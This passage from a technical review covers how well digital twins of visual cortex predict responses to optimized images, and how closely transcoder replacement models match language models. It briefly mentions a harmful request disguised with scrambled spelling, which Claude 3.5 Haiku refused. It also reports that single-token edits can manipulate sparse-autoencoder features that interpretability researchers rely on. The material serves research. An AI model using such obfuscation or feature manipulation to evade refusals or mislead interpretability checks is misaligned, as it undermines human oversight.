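The researchers also tried the harder task of raising one site's activity while keeping all the other recorded sites at baseline. This comes closer to the quantitative standard because the twin has to predict a particular value for every other site. The image search failed for 21 of the 62 target sites. The images it did produce drove the target beyond its natural maximum at 19 of the 62 sites (31%). These images generally excited the other sites less than images optimized only to raise the target's activity, but many of the sites viewed overlapping parts of the scene, and the researchers could control them only partly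 independently. The 2019 paper calls the control unprecedented but "not yet perfect", and suggests that more accurate networks would improve it.

### How accurate the predictions are for optimized images

An image can drive a site's response above its natural maximum even if the twin's prediction for that image is far off. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, measured prediction accuracy directly. They used recordings of V4 responses in three macaques, both to rendered objects over photographs and to abstract patterns made by an optimization procedure. They built encoding models from 38 image networks, fit them only to the responses to the rendered objects, and then predicted the responses to both kinds of image.

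The analysis included only sites that responded consistently when the same image was repeated. With a model based on ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and measured responses exceeded 0.6 at 85% of sites for held-out naturalistic images, but at only 38% for synthetic images. No site had a correlation below 0.4 on naturalistic images, but 40% did on synthetic ones. The drop varied widely across sites, with some remaining predictable and others that had seemed well modelled becoming hard to predict.

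These figures don't contradict the success of Bashivan and colleagues in driving V4 sites. For example, a twin might predict that five images will produce responses of 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4, in units where the natural maximum is 1. If the site actually responds with 1.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.8, three of the images exceed the natural maximum, but each prediction is more than twice the actual response, and the correlation across the five images is negative.

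The optimizer's curse probably explains only part of the loss. Optimizing an image on one network selects for that network's errors, and for another network's errors only where the two share them. The images in the 2018 experiment were optimized on AlexNet, but Ren and Bashivan found the loss across many networks, including ResNet-50, which suggests that much of it occurs because the images are unfamiliar.

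They also considered whether the networks lacked the features needed for synthetic images. When they fitted the regression to synthetic images instead, the model predicted responses to other synthetic images better, but it had almost no success on naturalistic images. The features could therefore account for either set of responses, but the weights that worked for one set didn't work for the other.

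Their comparison of ResNet-50's layers is an example of underspecification. Many layers predicted responses to naturalistic images about equally well, and at many sites the first layer was almost as good as the best. On synthetic images, however, later layers did substantially better at many sites. The best layer for synthetic images was on average 1.29 layers later than the best one for naturalistic images. A researcher who chooses a layer by its score on held-out natural images may therefore pick one that does badly on optimized images.

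Models that scored higher on naturalistic images still tended to score higher on synthetic ones. Performance on standard tests of recognizing objects in unusual images did not predict success. Adversarially robust networks, which are trained to resist small image changes designed to mislead them, often did substantially better than ordinary ones, but their degree of robustness didn't predict their score. Ren and Bashivan also got more accurate predictions by combining several models into an ensemble.

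### Closing the loop within a day

Lad and colleagues point out that twins similar in design to theirs have passed a closed-loop test. In that test, researchers recorded more than 1,200 single neurons in V4 of two macaques and built a twin on an adversarially robust ResNet-50. In each loop, they recorded responses to natural images, trained the twin, chose the six neurons it predicted best, generated those neurons' MEIs and recorded from the same neurons again, all on the same day. As controls for each neuron, they chose from 5,000 photographic crops the seven with the highest predicted responses, matched to the MEI in size, position and contrast.

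The researchers could compare responses for 55 neurons in one monkey. The MEIs drove these neurons significantly more strongly than the photographic crops did, so they met the ordinal standard against a demanding control. The average correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.61 for both ordinary test photographs and the images shown in the second session. This looks much better than Ren and Bashivan's result.

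Some of the difference arises because the second set contained seven natural crops for every MEI, so the correlation mostly reflects accuracy on natural images with extreme predicted responses. The model also predicted these neurons unusually well. Across all the recorded neurons, the average correlation on natural photographs was only 0.43. The robust network may have helped too, which would be consistent with Ren and Bashivan's findings.

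Prediction accuracy can also vary between neurons even when the averages are equal. The standard deviation of the correlations was 0.11 for ordinary photographs and 0.20 for the second set. Some of the increase may be sampling noise, but the twin may also have predicted some neurons well on photographs and poorly in the second session.

The predicted firing rates did not always match the measured ones in scale, so this experiment did not fully meet the quantitative standard. The researchers think the mismatch probably came from slow drifts in some neurons' overall firing rates. Drift should affect a neuron's responses to every image in the session, not just the optimized ones. To check this, a researcher could take the regression line described earlier for shrinkage and fit it to the responses to ordinary photographs from the same session. If the line fits the photographs well but the MEIs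 fall below it, the twin overpredicts responses to MEIs specifically.

### Looking for several images that excite one neuron

An MEI is one image, but a neuron may respond equally strongly to many. Ding et al. (2022) extended the inception loop to look for this invariance in mouse V1, using sets of diverse images for each neuron. For many neurons, the images differed mainly in phase (the positions of the light and dark parts of a pattern), and only within a limited region. The classical division of V1 neurons into simple and complex cells can't explain this, so Ding et al. proposed a new model in which the invariance to phase is local.

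To show that a neuron is invariant across a set of optimized images, researchers have to find that its measured responses to those images are nearly equal, as well as stronger than its responses to controls. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes to its MEI, 6 to another optimized image that the twin rates almost as highly, and 4 to the best control. Both optimized images drive the neuron more strongly than the control does, but the neuron clearly distinguishes between them.

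### Checks that stay inside the computer

Some studies that use optimized images never show them to the animal. Lad and colleagues obtained their recordings from a study of macaque neurons that are excited by one visual feature and suppressed by another. That study generated images with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each neuron and relied on two indirect checks.

One check used 75 photographs that the monkeys had already seen. For each neuron, the researchers took the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses and checked how the recorded responses to them ranked. Both predictions were generally right for neurons with graded responses to most images. For neurons that stay near baseline most of the time, the twin identified images that evoke strong responses but not those that evoke weak ones, since the response has little room to fall. This check tests only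 the ranking of responses to natural photographs, and choosing the best of 75 is a far weaker search than gradient ascent.

For the other check, they gave the optimized images to a second twin. In V1 it had the same architecture but different random starting weights, and in V4 it had a different architecture. The second twin also predicted extreme responses, compared with its predictions for 200,000 natural images. This agreement makes it less likely that the search exploited a weakness peculiar to one network. But both twins learned from the same recordings, so if two features always occurred together in the training photographs, both could attribute the neuron's response to the wrong one.

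Lad and colleagues (2026), who tried to describe neurons in words, also tested their generated pictures only on the digital twin. They adjusted each picture's position, size and rotation to get the most extreme prediction. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the predicted response to the best picture exceeded the 95th percentile of predicted responses to natural photographs. Random photographs with the same adjustments reached that level for only 8.8% of neurons. Predicted responses to pictures meant to suppress neurons fell below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of V4 neurons with graded responses, but for only 56.6% of those in V1.

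These percentages all come from predicted responses, so the experiment did not test either standard on real neurons. The percentile criterion is also fairly lenient. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 images, but the researchers derived each description from only the top 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures may reach the same tail of the distribution without matching those 15.

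They also warn that the models involved share biases. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images that overlaps heavily with the training data of the captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin's core. A picture could therefore get a high prediction partly because all these models handle the same kinds of image well. Random ImageNet photographs benefit from these biases too, so the biases can't explain the whole difference. But the comparison can't show that the descriptions hold for images unlike those in ImageNet.

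### What makes the results look better than they are

Most of these studies test only neurons that the twin already predicts well. Lad and colleagues required a correlation above 0.4 with the average response to natural test images, which 84% of V1 neurons and 52% of V4 neurons met. The 96.1% success rate in both areas therefore covers about 81% of the recorded neurons in V1 and only about half in V4. Nobody knows how often the method would have worked on the neurons left out.

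Excluding unreliable neurons is reasonable because a failed prediction may come from the recording. But a threshold on the raw correlation can also exclude reliable neurons that the twin models badly, and those neurons are evidence against the twin. Ren and Bashivan avoided this problem by selecting sites with consistent responses, regardless of how well any model predicted them.

Their results also suggest that a threshold on natural images offers limited protection against poor predictions on optimized ones. With the ResNet-50 model, every site they analysed on naturalistic images scored at least 0.4, so a cutoff at that level would have excluded none of them. On synthetic images, 40% of sites scored below 0.4. Lad and colleagues used different recordings and scoring methods, so the percentage may differ for their twins.

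Walker and Sinz selected even more strictly. They started with the more reliable half of the neurons and kept those in the top 30% for both the full twin and the simpler model. From these, they favoured neurons for which the full twin had the largest advantage over the simpler model. The 150 chosen neurons were at most 7.5% of those recorded in each mouse. This preference probably helped the MEIs in the comparison with the simpler model's images, because the simpler model described these neurons relatively badly. It affects the comparisons with Gabor patches and photographs less directly.

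Controls can also be weaker than they appear. The mouse experiment used the twin to select both the best Gabor patch and the best photograph, so the twin's errors could have excluded better ones. Searching few candidates also weakens a control. If responses to photographs followed a normal distribution, the strongest of 640 would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.7 for 5,000 photographs and the earlier figure of 4.9 for 1.2 million. An optimized image that produces a stronger response than the best of 640 photographs may therefore still be matched by other natural images. Real neurons often respond strongly to only a few images, which could make the difference between small and large searches greater.

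Noise in the measurements can bias the comparison in either direction. Bashivan and colleagues counted a success if the best of five optimized images exceeded the natural maximum, and the highest of five noisy measurements tends to be too high. The natural maximum also tends to be too high because it is the highest of 640 noisy measurements, which makes it harder to exceed. Recording new responses to the best optimized image and the best natural image would remove both biases.

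Saturation can hide differences between a good image and a mediocre one. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is

r = 100u / (1 + u)

where u is the strength of the drive that the image provides. A drive of 19 produces 95 spikes per second and a drive of 9 produces 90. The weaker image provides less than half the drive but gets about 95% of the response. If the twin finds only the weaker image, the researcher will still see a response close to the neuron's limit. This may be one reason why 87% of V4 sites exceeded 95% of their natural maximum but only 66% exceeded the maximum itself.

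Because neurons saturate, a twin can also easily meet the ordinal standard without meeting the quantitative one. The last stage of the twin in the mouse experiment is linear for positive inputs, so it doesn't stop the prediction from exceeding the neuron's maximum firing rate. Earlier stages could learn to level off, but only if the training photographs drove the neuron hard enough to show where its response levels off.

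### When ordinal success is enough

For many questions about tuning, researchers only need to know which image produces the stronger response. Walker and Sinz asked whether Gabor patches are the best stimuli for neurons in mouse V1. The MEIs instead contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and they produced stronger responses than the best Gabor patches in 131 of 150 neurons. This is good evidence against the textbook view that Gabor patches are the best stimuli for those neurons, even if the twin's predictions were much too high. Photographs chosen from a set of only 5,000 often closely resembled the MEIs, so these features are also common in natural scenes.

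The same applies when the aim is to control a neuron. A member of the team behind the V4 experiments argued in an MIT News report that the models are "already useful" whether or not anyone understands how they work. An experimenter who needs to drive a site strongly can measure its response and keep the images that work.

An image that excites a neuron more than the controls do may still not be the best possible one. Walker and Sinz ran their loop once and suggest further rounds that would test images close to each MEI. An MEI is also of little use for predicting a neuron's responses to other images. When they used each MEI as a linear filter to predict responses to natural photographs, it did worse than the image from the simpler model, although the MEI excited the neuron more.

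Other conclusions depend on the size of the predicted response. Using the twin, Walker and Sinz estimated that only 1.6% of masked photographs would produce more than half the response to a neuron's MEI. If the neuron's true response to its MEI is 100 but the twin predicts 125, the cutoff will be 62.5 instead of 50. Even if the twin predicts the responses to photographs exactly, the estimate will then leave out every photograph that produces a response between 50 and 62.5, and the neuron will appear more selective than it is.

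## What do inputs built to make models fail or disagree reveal that natural tests miss?

Inputs built to make models fail or disagree can distinguish models that perform equally well on natural data. They also expose two faults that natural data rarely reveal. A surrogate may react strongly to a change that hardly affects the target, or ignore a change that affects it greatly.

### Images on which two models disagree

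Two surrogates that predict natural data well must mostly agree on that data, so researchers need many recordings to tell which is better. A controversial stimulus is an input designed to make two models' predictions conflict, so the target's response must contradict at least one of them.

In the two-variable example, the correct surrogate predicts x1 and the faulty one predicts −x1 + 2x2, so their predictions differ by 2(x2 − x1). On natural inputs, this difference has a standard deviation of only 0.2. If the noise variance is three times the signal variance, it takes about 300 natural trials to distinguish the surrogates by two standard errors. Among inputs of length 3, they disagree most at about (−2.1, 2.1), where they predict −2.1 and 6.4. That difference is 4.9 times the noise standard deviation, so a single trial would usually be enough to identify the correct surrogate.

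In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) used this method to compare nine handwritten-digit classifiers as models of how people recognize images. For each of the 36 possible pairs, they searched for images that the two models confidently classified as different digits. Thirty people then rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits, for 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits. A model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and people's ratings. The table gives the scores for seven of the nine models.

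| Model | Ordinary digits | Controversial images |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.919 | 0.434 |
| Same design, also trained on non-digits | 0.918 | 0.498 |
| Capsule network | 0.921 | 0.439 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.921 | 0.490 |
| Capsule network that classifies by reconstruction | 0.912 | 0.566 |
| Pixel-by-pixel comparison with training digits | 0.675 | 0.621 |
| Analysis by Synthesis | 0.779 | 0.671 |

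The top five models were within 0.01 of one another on ordinary digits but up to 0.13 apart on controversial images. Analysis by Synthesis, which learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for a new image, was second worst on ordinary digits and best on controversial ones. A researcher who used only the natural test would have rejected it. But most of the other models are still a better choice for someone who only needs predictions about ordinary digits.

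The tie on ordinary digits arose partly because all five networks misclassified fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for differences. In a second experiment, 60 people rated small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, along with controversial images made for seven models. The model with the highest score on the photographs, 0.89, scored only 0.17 on the controversial images. Two networks with the same architecture scored 0.80 and 0.83 on the photographs but 0.16 and 0.35 on the controversial images. The second network had also learned to estimate how probable an image is.

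The ratings in this second experiment may not reflect what people would report without prompting. Some participants in pilot runs had rated every synthetic image zero, so Golan and colleagues told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognize. They also used only one trained network for each model, so some of the differences between models could come from the random seed rather than the design.

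### Different images with the same activations

Researchers use metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same response in a system, to find changes that a model wrongly ignores. In the two-variable example, (2, 2) and (0, 1) are metamers for the faulty surrogate, which outputs 2 for both, but not for the target, which outputs 2 for one and 0 for the other. Natural data would rarely reveal this difference because they contain almost no inputs like (0, 1).

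Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers from 400 photographs. They chose a stage of an image-recognition network and, for each photograph, adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. The network's later computations then matched too, including its classification. Participants sorted these metamers into 16 categories. If the network discarded only information that people also ignore when recognizing objects, participants should have put each metamer in the same category as the original photograph.

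People could usually recognize metamers matched to photographs at a network's early stages, but their accuracy fell nearly to chance for the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. The networks classified these images as well as they classified the photographs. This happened with all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, which had 22 and 21 participants. Three of these networks had ranked among the top four on a benchmark for predicting neural responses. Networks trained without labels showed the same failure, as did two speech-recognition networks in a test where 20 people tried to identify the spoken word.

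How well a model predicted brain responses did not indicate how well people recognized its metamers. Feather and colleagues compared the two measures across 26 visual models and four visual areas. The prediction scores were fairly similar across models, while metamer recognition varied widely, and the two were not significantly correlated in any area. Measurement noise can't explain this, because the measures were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.92 in the inferior temporal cortex. For 17 auditory models tested against functional MRI recordings, the correlation was −0.06 across the auditory cortex.

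These experiments measured what people recognized rather than how neurons responded. If a twin's core produces the same activations for a photograph and a metamer, the twin predicts that each neuron will respond identically to both. A person who can tell the two images apart must have some neurons that respond differently to them, but the twin may not model those neurons. A model can also easily pass the test without explaining anything about recognition. For example, a model that simply outputs its input has no misleading metamers.

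Most of the errors were specific to one network. Like people, other networks usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers, and the ones they did recognize were generally the ones people recognized. A researcher could use other networks to detect many misleading images before testing people. This would work less well for digital twins if they had learned the same error from the same recordings.

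### Small image changes tested on real neurons

A held-out test measures errors in a surrogate's predictions, whereas a search for a better image follows the slope of those predictions. The slope can be badly wrong even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose that the target is y = x, that x has variance 1 in natural data, and that the surrogate is

ŷ = x + 0.1 sin(100x).

The mean squared error is about 0.005, so the held-out R² is 0.995. But the surrogate's slope is 1 + 10 cos(100x), which ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign for almost half of all inputs. A natural test set rarely contains two nearly identical images, so it does not test whether the surrogate correctly predicts the effect of a small change.

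Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, used a twin to design small changes to photographs that should maximally alter the response of each of 21 sites in one macaque's inferior temporal cortex. They then showed the monkey the original and altered photographs, retrained the twin on the responses, and repeated the process over six days. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel values, on a scale where turning one pixel from black to white has size 1.73. People detected a change of size 1 only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

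Even changes of size 1 affected the neurons. Changes of size 10 to photographs from categories that a site responded to weakly drove 17 sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the categories they responded to most strongly. Random noise of the same size had much less effect than the designed changes, which may be why earlier work underestimated how sensitive these neurons are.

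Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive the units of image-recognition networks were, relative to each unit's normal range of responses. Units in a standard network were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons, while units in two adversarially robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The neurons' measured sensitivity is a lower bound, because a better twin might have found more effective changes, so the true gap between the neurons and the standard network may be smaller than tenfold. These comparisons involve the networks' own units, so they do not directly measure how well a twin predicts the change in a neuron's response.

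The researchers in this study chose the network for their twin by three criteria, including how well it predicted responses to photographs and how strongly changes designed on it affected the neurons. The same layer of the same network ranked best on all three. The designed changes seemed to distinguish the candidates more clearly, but unlike the controversial digits, they did not reverse the ranking.

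Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tried to make neurons respond to one kind of image as if it were another. They recorded from face-selective areas in two macaques and trained a classifier to tell from the neural responses whether the animal was looking at a human or a monkey face. The classifier was about 98% accurate on unaltered faces. They altered human faces in several ways to make the responses resemble those to monkey faces. One method used a twin fitted to 22 neurons in one monkey. The twin explained about 40% of the variance in those neurons' responses to held-out images.

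At the largest change tested, the classifier labelled 19% of the images from the best twin-based method as monkey faces, compared with 21% for an image-translation network trained on human and monkey faces without neural data. The twin was more useful for changing what people saw, since people classified 64% of the images from its best method as monkey faces. When the researchers tried to make noise look like a human face, blending in a real face worked better than using the twin. They conclude that the twin-based images were less successful than the twin had predicted.

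Images designed to fool ordinary image-recognition networks had almost no effect on the neurons or on people. The networks misclassified half of the altered human faces when the mean squared change per pixel was only 2.1, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 255. The most effective method for fooling people needed a change of about 750. Yuan and colleagues caution that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because they could search the networks directly but had to rely on an imperfect model of the brain.

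Differences in method may explain why, in macaques, Guo and colleagues found strong effects with changes less than half the size of the smallest that Yuan and colleagues tested. Guo and colleagues tried to shift one site's firing rate, which is easier than making the whole recorded population respond as it would to another category. They also used a robust network and kept retraining it on the neurons' responses to the altered images. Between the second and sixth days, the measured effect of changes of size 1 grew 2.7-fold. A weak effect may therefore mean that the surrogate is too inaccurate to find the changes that matter, not that the neurons are insensitive.

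### Interpretable features in language models

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small changes to a text alter the features that researchers use to interpret a language model. A sparse autoencoder is like a transcoder, but reconstructs a layer's activations from those same activations. The team used autoencoders for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and for Meta's Llama 3, with short texts from four datasets. They replaced or added a single token, chosen to alter the active features, and compared the features before and after.

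In most of the settings tested, tiny changes of this kind could manipulate the features without notably affecting the language model's own activations. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between the text's active features and those of an unrelated text. A researcher relying on the features would think the model was representing different content, although its activations had barely changed. The usual scores for reconstruction and interpretability do not measure how easily the features can be manipulated in this way.

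However, the list of active features can change without a large reconstruction error. The overlap measure gives every feature on the list equal weight, so if one feature's activation falls from 0.01 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 0.01, the overlap falls but the reconstruction stays almost the same. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against relying on the features' labels than against the autoencoder's numerical accuracy. Li and colleagues think transcoders could have the same weakness, but they did not test them. The idea is plausible because transcoders also turn features on and off at a threshold.

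### When worst-case errors matter

One objection to all these tests is that they use inputs that don't occur in ordinary use. A model of digit recognition that fails on specially constructed noise may still work well on handwriting. Every imperfect model will also fail somewhere if researchers search hard enough.

But optimizing an image on a surrogate is also a search, and searching for high predictions can lead to nearly the largest possible error. In the two-variable example, the largest possible error among inputs of length 3 is 8.49, and the input with the highest prediction has an error of 8.05. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, the largest possible error among images of typical length is 50. Searching only for a strong stimulus gave an error of about 22, which is 45 times the typical error.

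Real searches are usually more constrained than this. Walker and Sinz, for example, blurred their images and averaged over four twins. Feather and colleagues left out such constraints to expose a network's own errors. When they required smoother images, people recognized the metamers more often, though still much less often than natural photographs. An unconstrained test may therefore overstate the errors in a constrained search, but constraints do not remove them.

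The low scores on controversial images also reflect more than worst-case performance. Each digit model belonged to only 8 of the 36 pairs, so 560 of the 720 images were designed to separate other models. The small convolutional network's score of 0.43 suggests that it also did badly on many of those.

Many in-silico experiments involve no optimization. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose their moving noise patterns without using the twin, and it accurately estimated the preferred orientation of strongly tuned mouse neurons. The twin's performance on the worst possible image would have been a poor predictor of that accuracy. For such experiments, a more relevant test is to hold out a whole category of images. When Yuan and colleagues did this with unaltered images, models predicted responses to the held-out categories about as poorly as they predicted responses to the deceptive images.

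## How closely does a transcoder replacement match a language model on ordinary and unusual prompts?

On ordinary text, the largest replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small research model picks the same next token as the original about half the time. On one prompt with heavily scrambled words, transcoder features failed to explain most of how the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku processed those words. Researchers have measured the match much more thoroughly on ordinary text than on unusual prompts, so it is still unclear how quickly the match worsens as prompts become stranger.

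### Agreement on ordinary text

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on 18L, a small 18-layer research model. The CLTs for 18L had between 300,000 and 10 million features. When the largest one replaced all of 18L's MLP layers, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The match rate rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs.

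Agreement of 50% is far above chance, since a language model chooses among thousands of possible tokens, but a replacement that changes the top token on half the prompts can't substitute for the original. The figure also depends on the test prompts, which were limited to those that 18L got right with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easiest prompts probably lowered agreement, while leaving out those that 18L got wrong may have raised it.

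The CLTs' reconstruction errors look smaller, but they measure the match layer by layer:

| Original model | Features in largest CLT | Average active features per token | Normalized reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Haiku's CLT had three times as many features as 18L's, but almost twice the error. Haiku is a more capable model, and its CLT was trained on a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning data, whereas 18L's was trained only on pretraining text. Either difference could explain the larger error. The 50% agreement was measured on 18L and may not hold for Haiku.

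The interpretability company Goodfire obtained a similar result on a third model, GPT-2 Small, which is older and has 12 layers. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a CLT with about 590,000 features, far fewer than the largest CLT for 18L, reached 59% token accuracy with an average of 79 active features. This doesn't show that a smaller CLT works better, because the original models differ and the article doesn't explain how Goodfire chose the test tokens.

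### Why errors build up when every layer is replaced

Small errors in each layer can add up to a large disagreement in the model's final output. 18L has 17 MLP layers, because its first layer has none. If each replacement had an independent 4% chance of changing the top token, the chance that none of them changed it would be 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%.

Real errors aren't independent, because each layer's error changes the input to the next. Ignore attention for a moment, and let r be the residual stream entering a layer of the original model and r̂ the one entering the same layer of the replacement. If T is a per-layer transcoder, the difference between the two models after that layer is

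(r̂ − r) + [MLP(r̂) − MLP(r)] + [T(r̂) − MLP(r̂)].

The first term is the error inherited from earlier layers. The second is the original MLP's response to the altered input, which would occur even if this layer's transcoder were perfect. The third is the transcoder's error on an input that the original model did not produce, so training gives less assurance that this error is small.

Suppose the third term never has a length above b, and the second is never more than g times as long as the inherited error. After n layers, the total error is at most

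b · ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) / g.

For 17 layers and g = 0.1, this is about 40b. If inherited errors did not affect the MLPs' outputs, the limit would be 17b, and errors in random directions would typically add up to about 4b. Attention can make the error grow further, because the full replacement model computes its attention patterns from the altered residual stream.

This build-up doesn't appear in the local replacement model on the prompt it was made for, because error nodes correct each layer's output before the next layer receives it. To judge the transcoders, researchers have to measure how much of the output depends on the error nodes. They need a separate test of whether the local replacement model and the original model respond alike to steering and ablation.

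### Completeness and replacement scores

Researchers draw the local replacement model as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the possible output tokens, and each edge gives one node's contribution to another. To score a graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

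B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores for an attribution graph. The completeness score is the fraction of a node's input that comes from features or embeddings instead of error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the fraction of end-to-end paths that run from an embedding to the output entirely through features.

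The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at a token of the prompt. At each step, the walk follows an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's rescaled weight. It can end only at a token or at an error node, which has no inputs. Completeness is more lenient because it also counts the explained steps of walks that end at an error node.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". With 10 million features each, the two kinds of transcoder scored as follows:

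| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLT | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the features explain a typical step about equally well in both graphs. The difference in replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps. If every node received a share c of its input from features or embeddings, a path of k steps would have a replacement score of cᵏ. The scores would then imply paths of about 2.2 steps for the CLT and 4.0 for the PLT. On another prompt, an analogy between capital cities, the researchers measured average path lengths of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLT.

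Part of the CLT's advantage may be misleading. In the PLT's graph for the analogy, one path passes through seven steps of features for Copenhagen. The CLT merges these steps into features in the first layer. If the original model does work through several steps, the CLT scores higher even though it represents them less accurately.

The researchers also averaged the scores over 260 snippets of ordinary text. Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the averages most, and adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

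These averages describe full graphs, which are too big to read, so researchers prune them and count the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27.

A graph can also score well but miss the main step, because neither score measures how the model's attention patterns are formed. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributed the answer "B" to features that activate after the letter B on the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention.

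### A scrambled prompt

The same work's clearest failure on an unusual prompt involves a harmful request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes over the scrambled words are error nodes. Features related to refusal are active at the start of the model's reply, but the graph does not show what activated them. Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by this, because the prompt is far from typical text and a CLT will probably predict the model's activity on it poorly.

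The way transcoders learn supports this explanation. A transcoder has a limited number of features, and training favours those that reduce the total error most. A feature that is useful once in a million tokens reduces the total error a thousandth as much as one that is useful once in a thousand, if both reduce it equally each time they are active. The transcoder may therefore have no features for patterns that the original model can process but that rarely occur. The researchers say that their feature dictionaries are too small to cover every concept the model might have learned.

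Such failures barely affect the average score. If the reconstruction error is 11% on 99 of 100 tokens and 100% on the other, and the outputs vary equally on both kinds of token, the average error is about 12%.

This is only one prompt, and the researchers do not compare it with the same request in normal spelling. It shows that error nodes can dominate a graph, but not how often this happens or how much scrambling is needed. The failure is at least easy to detect, because researchers can calculate the transcoder's error exactly on any prompt.

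### Simplified transformers on new kinds of input

Researchers had seen simplified models fail on unfamiliar inputs before they used transcoders for circuit tracing. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on controlled tasks, including processing Dyck languages (strings of correctly matched brackets) and completing computer code. They simplified the models' internal representations with methods such as dimensionality reduction and clustering, then compared the simplified versions with the originals on both familiar data and generalization splits, which are test sets that differ systematically from the training data.

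The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on the generalization splits. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version failed. Other times the simplified version generalized better than the original, which would lead a researcher to believe that the original had learned a more general rule than it had.

The earlier two-variable example shows how dimensionality reduction can cause this. The inputs x1 and x2 are nearly equal in natural data, so their average retains about 99.75% of the variance. If the target outputs x1, a model that outputs the average has a mean squared error of only 0.0025 on natural inputs. But at the ablated point (0, 2), it outputs 1 while the target outputs 0. The average omits the difference between x1 and x2, which is small in natural data but matters in the ablation experiment.

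Friedman and colleagues studied small, controlled tasks and did not use transcoders, so the gaps they measured can't be used to estimate the size of the gap for a modern replacement model. Researchers could still apply their method by holding out a whole kind of text when training a transcoder, then comparing its error on that text with its error on ordinary held-out text.

### Tests by language, format and wording

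Researchers can use publicly released transcoders to measure errors on many kinds of text without training their own. Google's Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders and sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 family, which has models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Shabalin and Piotrowski also used public transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and for Qwen 3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, as well as cross-layer transcoders for two smaller models.

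But published error figures for separate languages, subjects or chat formats are hard to find. Recent studies that vary the text often don't measure this error. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests the written labels of features in Gemma Scope 2's sparse autoencoders across languages, scripts and rewordings. In the experiments with single-token changes described earlier, Li and colleagues measured which features were active.

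A transcoder's feature labels can be wrong even when its reconstruction is accurate, and vice versa. For example, if a feature labelled "French cooking" also activates on Italian recipes, its label is wrong, but the transcoder may still accurately reproduce the MLP's output on those recipes.

Goodfire found a feature in GPT-2 Small that played a much narrower role in one task than a label based on ordinary text would suggest. The task was to continue prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In ordinary text, the feature was most active just before numbers under 30, in contexts that included timestamps and forum posts. But across about a hundred versions of the prompt with different starting years, it contributed to the prediction only when the year was 1711. Goodfire had selected its features using the 1711 prompt, which makes the feature's activity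 there less surprising.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* varies conversation length. It calculates completeness and replacement scores for sparse autoencoder features on 300 held-out conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns. When the researchers combined features over each turn, those from a "nested" dictionary scored higher than those from a standard one, even though the nested dictionary had a slightly larger normalized reconstruction error per token (0.167 against 0.162).

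As with the macaque photographs, a surrogate can look worse than it is on a test set where the target's output varies less. Suppose the squared error is 0.1 on both English prose and a rigid form letter, but the variance of the target's output is 1 on the prose and 0.5 on the letter. The normalized errors are then 10% and 20%. Reporting the absolute errors as well would show that they are equal.

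### What an image generator loses

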